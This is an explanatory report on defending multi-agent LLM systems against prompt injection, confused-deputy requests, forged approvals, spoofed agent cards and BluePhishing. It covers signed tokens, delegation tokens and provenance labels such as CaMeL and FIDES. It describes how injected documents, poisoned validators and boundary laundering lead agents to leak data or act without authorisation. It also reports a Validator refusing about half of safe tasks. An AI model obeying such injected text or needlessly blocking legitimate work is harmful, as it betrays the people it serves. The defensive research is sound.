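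*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) tests intermediaries more directly. In one scenario, a student who wants to meet someone tries to get a mutual acquaintance to host a gathering and invite that person without revealing who is behind it. This attack succeeded less often than others in the study because the student's agent often refused to send the request or the acquaintance's agent failed to issue the invitation.

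In the other scenario, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a single weekday, and the attacker combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's weekly calendar. Each request looked harmless, and none of the agents could see the other conversations. The professor's agent disclosed the free times and named the events on the calendar in every run. The attacker failed to reconstruct the week only when the students' agents made mistakes in relaying or recording the answers.

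## What signed credentials stop and what they let through

Bob could refuse any request that arrives without proof of approval, and have ordinary software, rather than his model, check the proof. The usual proof is a signed token, which contains a short record of what someone has approved and a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Unlike sending a message by several routes, this works even if every gateway is hostile, but somebody has to issue and protect the keys.

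### How a signed, single-use token works

Suppose the firm runs an approval service for payroll requests, and Charlie needs the payroll total for March. If the service approves the request, it writes a record with a task number, the permitted action, the data the action covers, an expiry time and a nonce. It then computes a code from the whole record and a secret key. HMAC, a common method, uses the same key to create and check the code.

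Charlie sends the record and the code to Bob along with his request. Before Bob's tool runs, his software

1. recomputes the code from the record and its own copy of the key, and rejects the token if the two codes differ;
2. compares the task, action and data in the record with what Bob is about to do;
3. checks that the token has not expired;
4. looks for the nonce in a list of used ones, rejects the token if it finds it, and otherwise adds it to the list.

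| What Alice tries | Result |
|---|---|
| She writes her own token | She has no key, so the code is wrong |
| She changes "payroll total" to "individual salaries" in a real token | The code no longer matches the record |
| She resends a token that Charlie has used | The nonce is on the list |
| She attaches an unused token to a different request | The task or the data does not match |
| She persuades Charlie to ask for the approval himself | Every check passes if the service approves |

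The list of nonces has to last at least as long as the tokens are valid. If a restart clears it, Alice can reuse a token that has not yet expired. Imitating a label in Bob's context does not help her, because the software checks the code without using the model.

With HMAC, anyone who can check a token can also forge one, so it suits agents run by a single operator. With public-key signatures, the issuer signs a token with a private key and others check it with the public key, so Bob's firm could verify another company's tokens without being able to create them.

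### Four agents and a compromised reviewer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested such a token in a four-agent system. The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator approves or refuses the task, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email headers from the Enron archive. The Researcher and the Validator run on Gemma 4 31B. The team wrote 60 tasks and labelled 36 safe and 24 unsafe.

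Before it acts, the Executor can check for a valid token and run a "policy oracle", ordinary code that checks whether its own rules permit the action, whatever the Validator concluded.

In the first attack, memory poisoning, a compromised routine takes the Validator's place. It forges an approval without calling the model, and since it has the signing key, it also produces a valid token. Safin and colleagues use two measures to describe what follows:

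Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks executed / all unsafe tasks

Judgment Bypass Rate = attacked unsafe tasks that got past the Validator's real review / all attacked unsafe tasks

With both checks off, the Executor carried out every unsafe task in all three runs, 72 in total, but it carried out none with both on. The Judgment Bypass Rate was 100% either way, so the Validator was just as compromised with the checks on. A study that reported only the Unsafe Action Rate would have made the Validator look sound, and an operator who later relied on its approvals somewhere without the Executor's checks would have had no protection.

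The team then switched the two checks on separately, again with an attacker who held the key:

| Executor's checks | Unsafe Action Rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Token and policy | 0% |

The token added no protection because the attacker could sign whatever the forged approval required. As Safin and colleagues write, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". A token should still stop an attacker without the key at the first step above, but they did not test that attacker.

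The experiment shows that the software enforces its rules, but the setup largely determines these percentages. A routine that always approves gives a Judgment Bypass Rate of 100% by construction, and with no further check its approvals always reach execution. The team ran the comparison of separate checks only once, on the 60 tasks, but more runs would probably have changed little because the outcome depends so little on a model.

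Testing whether the rules are right is harder. The first policy copied the labels that the team used for grading, so it was almost certain to pass. The second policy did not use the labels. It was a handwritten list of permitted actions and the data each action may access. It also let no unsafe task through, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

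That perfect agreement means the Validator was unnecessary in this test, because the action and the data were enough to sort every task correctly. They aren't enough in the salary case, because a policy that lets Charlie read individual salaries for the monthly accounts would also let him read them for Alice. A policy check works well against actions that nobody in Charlie's position should ever take, such as deleting the payroll records.

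### A forged approval inside a document

In the second attack, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims someone has already approved the task and gives an invented confidence score and source. The Validator, whose software is unmodified, then reads the Researcher's summary without being told where the claim came from.

The Validator approved none of the 72 unsafe tasks, even with the Executor's checks off. But it became so cautious that it also refused many safe tasks, 64 of 108 with the checks off and 53 of 108 with them on. The checks cannot explain the difference between these two counts, because they can only block tasks that the Validator has approved. Safin and colleagues attribute it to variation in the model's judgement. So an attacker who cannot get anything harmful done may still stop about half of a system's legitimate work by planting a clumsy forgery.

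To reduce these refusals, the team added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. It is another call to the same model, with instructions to delete any claim that another agent has reviewed or approved the task or that no further oversight is needed. It cannot approve or block anything.

| Measure | Without the Observer | With the Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks refused | 53 of 108 (49.1%) | 8 of 108 (7.4%) |
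| Unsafe tasks the Validator approved | 0 of 72 | 3 of 72 (4.2%) |
| Unsafe tasks executed | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The three new mistakes suggest that the Validator's earlier record came more from general suspicion than from good judgement. With the obvious forgery gone, it had to assess each task on its merits and sometimes got it wrong. The mistaken approvals were the Validator's own, so their tokens were presumably valid, but the policy stopped them.

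The Observer may do much worse against a careful attacker. In a separate test, it scored all 60 clean documents 0 and all 60 attacked documents 1, which shows how conspicuous the forgery was. A passing remark that the finance team had "no objections" might get past the Observer and might also persuade the Validator. All of these results come from one model in one arrangement of agents.

### Signed agent cards

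Safin's agents could share a key because one operator ran them all. If Bob and Charlie belong to different companies, Bob's software first has to find out which address and key are really Charlie's. In the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), an agent publishes this information in an agent card, a file at a fixed place on its web domain that lists its address, abilities and login methods. The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that anyone who can alter a card can redirect calls to another machine or remove a login requirement.

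*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use agent cards, both identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker puts a prompt injection in the card's description of the agent, which the software reading the card copies into its model's context.

Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to sign a card. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, and signs it with a private key. The signature comes with the name of the key and can include a web address for the public key. The reader's software rebuilds the standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. TLS protects a card only while it crosses a connection, but the signature can still be checked after a registry has stored the card and passed it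 on.

Alice can publish a card in the name of Charlie's firm, sign it with her own key and give the address of her own public key, and the signature will verify. Bob's software will catch her only if it has its own list of keys or signers that it accepts for that firm. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the operator has to supply this policy, including what to do when someone revokes a key. Ghumare likewise separates checking the card's integrity from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A valid signature also doesn't make the card's description safe to put in a model's context, because an accepted signer could still have written an injection. The signature covers only the card, not the messages that the agents exchange afterwards.

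Signing is still optional under the A2A specification, which says that publishers may sign cards and that clients should verify any signatures they find. A client that follows this literally could accept a card after Alice has removed its signature. The protocol's Python library has a function that rejects unsigned cards, but developers have to call it. AG2 leaves both signing and verification off until a developer enables them. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, but that figure is not a count of those that sign their cards.

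### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

Once Bob's software has identified Charlie, it still has to check whose authority Charlie is using. People often handle this by giving an agent their own password or key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that the agent can then impersonate the user, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. Many agents also carry long-lived API keys, which anyone with a copy can use.

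A delegation token keeps the two identities apart. Charlie's software presents the finance manager's token and its own to a token service, which issues a new token for the request. In OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, the relevant part looks like this:

`{"sub": "finance-manager", "act": {"sub": "charlie"}}`

The first field identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent acting for that user. If Charlie passes the job to another agent, that agent's name goes in the second field and Charlie's moves one level further in, so the token keeps a history of the chain. Bob's software can apply a rule such as "Charlie may read individual salaries for the finance manager, but not for anyone else". However, under the standard, recipients must base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and earlier agents are listed only for information. A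 rule that blocks any request that has passed through an outside agent would therefore go beyond the standard.

The token also identifies the person whose authority Charlie uses, who may have had nothing to do with the request. Suppose Alice's invoice contains a hidden instruction to fetch the salary list, and Charlie reads it while working for the finance manager. Charlie's software obtains a genuine token that correctly names the finance manager and Charlie, but not Alice. The service would refuse a token issued on Alice's behalf. But as with Hardy's capabilities, Charlie's software could ask for one only if it could identify her as the source of the request.

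An agent may also discover partway through a task that it needs more authority. A2A lets it pause the task and ask for a credential or a person's approval, and the agent that assigned the task can pass the request further up the chain. Ghumare explains that the credential should be sent separately from these messages, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it. Pausing grants no authority, and agents should not assume that a credential received for one interruption covers later messages.

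### What existing systems lack

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assess agent systems by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. A sound system should still keep the agent within its delegated authority. They derive eight requirements from this and compare them with nine existing standards and token formats.

Besides OAuth and its token exchange, the nine include OpenID Connect, which signs people in, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key held by its rightful holder, so a thief can't use the token without that key. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. The ninth is the authorisation part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

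| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it, in the paper's reading |
|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's grant | Token Exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A token works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
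| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revoked authority stops working promptly everywhere | None |
| A log that resists tampering links each action to its chain | None |
| Software outside the model decides on access | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements. Combining SPIFFE with Macaroons would cover six, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them when one agent delegates to another.

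Individual entries in the table are less certain. The table marks three standards as having decisions made outside the model, but the paper's text describes this as a property of the deployment that none of them requires. The paper also rates MCP differently in two places on key changes, revocation and logging. Dantuluri and Sundi present the table as their own reading of the specifications and invite readers to check it.

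LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, frameworks that developers use to build agents, do worse. By default, they met none of the eight requirements. The researchers ran a scripted agent on LangGraph, where its forbidden tool calls went through, and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so the result means that developers have to add one. The researchers also cite a separate audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

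MCP offers partial protection. The July 2026 version of its authorisation rules restricts a token to the server it was meant for, but doesn't require agents to pass on less authority than they hold when they delegate. Many servers lack even this protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and coauthors of 7,973 public MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and coauthors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

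Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools, to show that the missing parts fit together. At each delegation it issues a new token that permits less than the last, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment with an ordinary shared credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker's token. A check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

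The average of 1.5 is the size of the task that the sub-agent had received. The simulation shows that the damage no longer grows with the environment. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, which is a useful test for programming errors, although 200,000 guesses would not be expected to find a valid cryptographic code. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's program identity, as the researchers had assumed.

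They also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, but it does so only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's grant. The broker would not stop Alice's invoice if the finance manager had let Charlie read individual salaries. The tests did not use a live model, and the code is not public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, so an independent test would be useful.

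### The state of the standards

RFC 8693, one of the pieces needed for delegation between companies, was finished in 2020, but others are still in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. OAuth 2.1 was on its fifteenth draft in 2026, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. NIST's August post describes two other projects as emerging: WIMSE, which covers the identity of programs that work across several systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. A third project, Transaction Tokens, comes closest to what Bob needs, because it would carry information about a request's authority along a whole chain of calls and help to narrow that authority at each step.

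Some proposals are at an earlier stage. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft from February, would let an agent reveal only selected parts of its card and prove its identity cryptographically. It was due to expire on 1 September 2026. Anyone can submit such drafts, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress.

NIST began its own project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, the agency published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity and minimal, temporary and easily revoked access, and for a strict separation between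 what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, which fits the results from Safin's pipeline.

The principles are guidance, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology cannot meet all of them. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, currently lists its status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued related final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. These guidelines apply to tokens in general.

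### A genuine identity for a malicious agent

Microsoft already sells an identity system for agents, called Entra Agent ID. It extends Entra, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. A developer creates a blueprint, a template from which an organisation can make many agents. The blueprint holds the credentials for logging in, and each agent identity made from it holds permissions (Compass Security, 2026).

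In November 2026, researchers at the security company Proofpoint showed how an outsider could use this system to get a malicious agent into an organisation. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* describes the attack:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own Entra environment and chooses the permissions it will request.
2. The attacker sends someone at the target organisation a link to Microsoft's real authorisation page.
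3. That person approves the request. Permissions that apply to the whole organisation need an administrator's approval, but ordinary users may be able to grant some others, depending on company policy.
4. Entra adds the blueprint to the organisation and lets it create agent identities, up to 250 of them.
5. The attacker logs in with the blueprint's credentials and obtains access tokens for those agents.

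IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* makes clear that Proofpoint demonstrated a technique and did not report an observed campaign, although TechRadar's headline suggests that criminals are already using the technique.

Stricter authentication can stop an impostor who copies a display name, but not this attack, in which the authorisation page, the agent's identity and its tokens are all genuine. The person who grants access is mistaken about who controls the agent. The attack even satisfies Dantuluri and Sundi's first requirement, because each action traces back to that person's grant.

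Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the person has no good way to judge the request. According to NIST's August post, people who see too many approval requests start approving them by reflex, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. A separate policy helps only if approving a request doesn't change the policy. In Safin's pipeline, nothing the Validator did could change the list of permitted actions, whereas in Entra, clicking "approve" gives the agent its permissions.

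Choosing developers carefully does not remove the risk either. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) showed that an attacker who breaks into an honest publisher and adds a credential to its blueprint can log in as any agent made from that blueprint, in any organisation. Ordinary third-party applications carry the same risk, as Datadog notes, but one blueprint can be used to create many agents with different permissions.

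Proofpoint recommends that organisations restrict who may approve agents from outside, give agents as few permissions as possible and monitor the audit log for new agents. Reviewing an agent's permissions afterwards can be difficult. IlSoftware.it reports that in Proofpoint's tests, Entra's portal did not show some permissions that agents inherit from a blueprint, and the researchers could find them only by inspecting a running agent's tokens. Malicious blueprints are easier to remove because a blueprint has the same ID in every organisation, so once one victim has identified it, others can search for that ID and delete the blueprint.

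## Tracking where information came from as it passes between agents

A delegation token can show Bob that Charlie is acting for the finance manager, but not that Charlie is asking because of something Alice wrote. To detect that, software has to record where Charlie's information came from and keep the record attached to the information as he summarises, rewords and forwards it. Siu and colleagues described a function that traces every input to its source, but only as an ideal. Several recent systems approximate it with labels that ordinary software stores outside the model, where Alice cannot edit them.

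### How labels combine

The method is called information-flow control and dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label that a value can carry. One is the set of people who may have influenced it, and the other is the set of people who may read it. If software computes z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

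readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When an agent combines two inputs, anyone who influenced either one may have influenced the result, and only someone allowed to read both is allowed to read the result. If Bob and Charlie can read one document, and Charlie and the finance manager can read another, only Charlie can read a summary of both.

Nobody can tell for certain which parts of its context a language model used to produce an output. The safe default is to assume that it used everything and to give the output all the labels in that context. The labels then persist even when a model rewords what it read. Charlie's sentence may share no words with Alice's message, but it carries her label because his model had read the message.

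Before an agent acts, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it came from trusted sources. It may send data only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known system of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find a colleague's address in the latest email and send that colleague a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

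1. The planner, a model that sees the user's request but no outside text, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email in a variable and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined reader, a second model with no tools. The reader has to return a value of the type that the program specifies, in this case an email address.
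4. The interpreter stores the address, which inherits the email's labels.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, this is a Python function that receives the tool's arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". If the address is not one that the user already trusts, the system can ask for approval.

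Using two models keeps an injected instruction away from the planner, but the instruction could still make the reader return the attacker's address. Willison proposed this separation in 2023, without labels, and credits the CaMeL paper with finding the flaw. Labels fix it by marking any address the reader returns as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy still applies.

With good enough labels, it may be unnecessary to bar the quarantined model from all tools. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent that has read untrusted text can still call tools, but only those its labels permit.

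### Benchmark results and running costs

Tests agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts, but they disagree about how much useful work it allows. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% for the original system. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and reports a much lower rate for an adapted version of CaMeL's published code:

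| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

Some of CaMeL's failures may come from the adaptation, and a test run by the developers of a rival system may understate CaMeL's performance. Still, Choi's team found a similar rate, 36.5%, for CaMeL's strict version.

*CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on small models. Across 15 models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite, which does not require a small model to write its own security plan or rules, let none through and used an average of 17,100 tokens per task. But agents with CapLite completed only about 29% of their tasks under attack, roughly the same as with CaMeL.

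*ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's delays to writing a program for each task, rewriting it after errors and calling the second model. The program gets very long when the planner has to prepare for things it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. On 17 tasks, CaMeL used 1.6 times as many input tokens and about 35 times as many output tokens. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

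### Two alternatives, FIDES and Agent-Sentry

CaMeL's planner has to write every branch of the program in advance, while the planner in FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can look at tool results as it goes. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if the result is less trusted than what the planner has already read. If the planner opens the variable, its context is labeled untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions. The planner can instead have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A policy may accept that answer, since a single bit can hardly carry an injection.

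With GPT-4o and policies switched on, no real attack on FIDES succeeded. An ordinary agent without policies fell for 152, and FIDES with its policies off fell for 21. The average completion rates across AgentDojo's four settings were

- 84% for an ordinary agent with no policies;
- 42% for an ordinary agent with policies;
- 50% for FIDES with policies.

Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. An operator who has to guess which fields an attacker will use should expect worse results.

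Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, object that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that companies normally require a person to approve an undefended agent's risky actions, and that benchmarks don't count this work. Labels reduce the work because the agent has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES with a planner that takes the labels and policies into account. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. An email with ten to-do items then needs one decision instead of ten, but if the user overlooks an injection in the email, the agent will treat the injection as trusted.

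*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) replaces handwritten policies with a classifier trained on patterns in where each tool-call argument came from during legitimate runs. If the classifier is unsure about a new call, the software checks the arguments against a list of known values from trusted sources. If that doesn't settle it, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. Sequeira and colleagues cite a 0% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, so Agent-Sentry may be the only one of the two that is usable there.

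However, it offers no guarantee, and 5.7% of the injections still got through. Its records of origin are also weaker, because the agent reports them itself in extra fields of each tool call. If the model is wrong about where a value came from, the classifier receives the same mistake.

### The salary request with labels attached

Suppose the finance manager tells Charlie to answer the day's messages and to ask Bob for any figures he needs. One message is Alice's question about what the staff earn. If both agents' software keeps labels, they look like this:

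| Step | What passes | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice writes to Charlie | A question about pay | Alice | Anyone |
| 2. Charlie writes to Bob | A request for the salary list | Alice, finance manager | Anyone |
| 3. Bob opens the records | The salary list | Payroll database | Finance manager, Charlie, Bob |
| 4. Bob replies to Charlie | The salary list | Alice, finance manager, payroll database | Finance manager, Charlie, Bob |
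| 5. Charlie replies to Alice | An answer based on the list | Alice, finance manager, payroll database | Finance manager, Charlie, Bob |

The rule about recipients allows step 4, since Charlie may read salaries, and blocks step 5, since Alice may not. But Charlie's software has to enforce that block, after the list has left Bob. Bob's software could apply a stricter rule and release individual salaries only if every source of the request may read them. Alice is one of the sources at step 2, so Bob's software would refuse at step 4.

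Neither rule depends on how Charlie words his request, whereas the onboarding-buddy attack on Microsoft's network worked because his wording hid Alice. The labels have to apply to individual fields, since an email's sender field deserves more trust than its body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that current agents do not enforce this distinction.

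These rules would also block a reply from Charlie that reveals nothing about salaries if his model had read the list before writing the reply. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which software registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients, and tracks which records an agent has encountered. Before a message is sent, a separate model compares it with those records, so it can catch a paraphrase and let a harmless reply through. However, the final decision on whether to send the message then depends on a model's judgement again.

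### When Charlie sends plain text

Now suppose Charlie's software sends Bob only the sentence "Please send the current salary list". Bob's software authenticates the sender and labels the sentence as coming from Charlie. The label doesn't list Alice as a source, so even the stricter rule allows the reply. If Bob's reply is also plain text, Charlie's software receives no list of permitted readers, and the check at step 5 may fail too.

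*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden request to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the text away from their planners, but the orchestrator put the summary inside its instruction to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the instruction as trusted and added a step that sent the email.

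Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is hard to avoid. If a hierarchy has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass the result of one tool to another, some user request will expose it.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call to another agent into an instruction and a set of variables, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels as they pass between agents. Charlie would have to write something like "answer the attached question" and attach Alice's question as a variable with her label, where Bob's policy could find her name. But Bob's planner could not read the question, so it could not choose which records to look up unless the instruction already specified them.

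The team tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attacks on each. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate represents about nine attacks, all involving boundary laundering. It probably understates the risk, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and did not target the boundary.

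The extra protection had a fairly small effect on task completion. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The results cover only hierarchies in which one agent calls another like a tool. The team also ran the tests without any data policies, so the results show that outside text could not add new actions but do not show that confidential data stayed with its permitted readers.

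### Spreading labels, policies and separate owners

Labels only get more restrictive as agents combine information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. If Charlie reads Alice's message in the morning and keeps it in his context, everything he writes for the rest of the day is labeled with Alice as a source, so Bob refuses his routine request for the monthly accounts.

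Some tasks conflict with the policy even when labels are precise. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. With FIDES, opening the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. Costa and colleagues count most such failures as intended behaviour.

Software can loosen the labels by trying to identify which messages influenced an answer, then generating the answer again from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a valid signature from a known maintainer could justify trusting a document more. Each method adds something else that can be wrong, such as the estimate of influence or the choice of whom to trust.

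Someone also has to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicate and inconsistent ones. Willison likes CaMeL but is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. CaMeL also checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs, for example to confirm that an approval always comes before a computer is disconnected from the network. If the check fails, the planner gets a description of the violation and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

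The problem would be harder if Charlie belonged to another company, because Bob's software would have to rely on that company to attach Alice's label and keep it. A signature on the label would prove who attached it, but not that the label was complete. Bob could treat every unlabelled message as untrusted. This would be safe but would block most legitimate requests from companies that don't use labels. The two companies would also need a common way to name people and groups, because one company's software can't interpret a group name like "finance" from the other.

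### Whether models use provenance when they can see it

It would be much simpler to print the labels in the context and let the model take them into account. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave models 450 tasks that required choosing the next tool call and its arguments, with enough trusted evidence to determine one right answer. They then added a statement that either supported that answer or competed with it, and presented the same statement once marked as a trusted current record and once marked as an untrusted outside source. The prompt also explained which sources had authority.

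Changing only the marker changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and in 1.7% with a supporting one. The table gives the share of wrong choices:

| Model | No added statement | Competing, marked untrusted | Competing, marked trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 14.7% |
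| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 31.7% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.2% |

The models use the marker, and Llama uses it a good deal, but on four of the five, a statement marked as untrusted still caused extra mistakes. Without the explanation of authority, the error rate for untrusted competing statements rose from 9.5% to 14.9% overall and from 2.7% to 20.8% on Mistral, with no clear difference on DeepSeek.

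An agent can also give the right answer while depending on the wrong source. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons across four models. Such an agent could pass every test but fail in use if a lookup returns nothing.

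The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so the rates don't predict how often deployed agents go wrong. All five models are open and much weaker than the best current models. The markers were plain text, so Alice could type them herself. Labels in the context are therefore useful mainly for planning, as in PRUDENTIA, while software outside the model enforces the rules.

### What the formal guarantees cover

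These systems have different proven guarantees. CaMeL's design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, although it can influence which existing branch runs. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly into places an attacker can see. An attacker may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a public page as many times as a secret number, so anyone with the page's access log can learn the number by counting the visits.

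Both kinds of guarantee leave open how to treat an agent whose job is to disclose information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference version that has the same plan and security software, but whose model never obeys outside text. By this definition, the agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also learn from the reference version. For example, if an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, but one that obtains a password reset code is a security failure.

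Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proved or refuted the security of 25 small example agents. The main theorem is about a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If the fence permanently removes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, then any plan is secure in this sense. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the times when the model follows an injection are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not when each step happens.

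An agent that reads an email and then a secret can leak the secret before it gives up its sending tool. If a user's approval covers the next message regardless of its content, an injected message can use up that approval. Requiring approval of the exact text prevents that leak, but an attacker who can measure how long replies take may still learn whether the secret matches the approved text.

A proof of relative security does not show that an agent is useful or that its plan is right. Software that blocks every call would pass, and if the firm's own plan had Charlie send salary figures to anyone who asked, sending them to Alice would count as intended disclosure. Dongol does not cover attacks that misuse an agent without leaking anything, or systems with several agents. For multi-agent systems, the closest result is Peters-Gill and colleagues' argument that multi-CaMeL keeps outside text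 from adding steps anywhere in a hierarchy of agents. This holds only if every agent in the hierarchy runs their interpreter.
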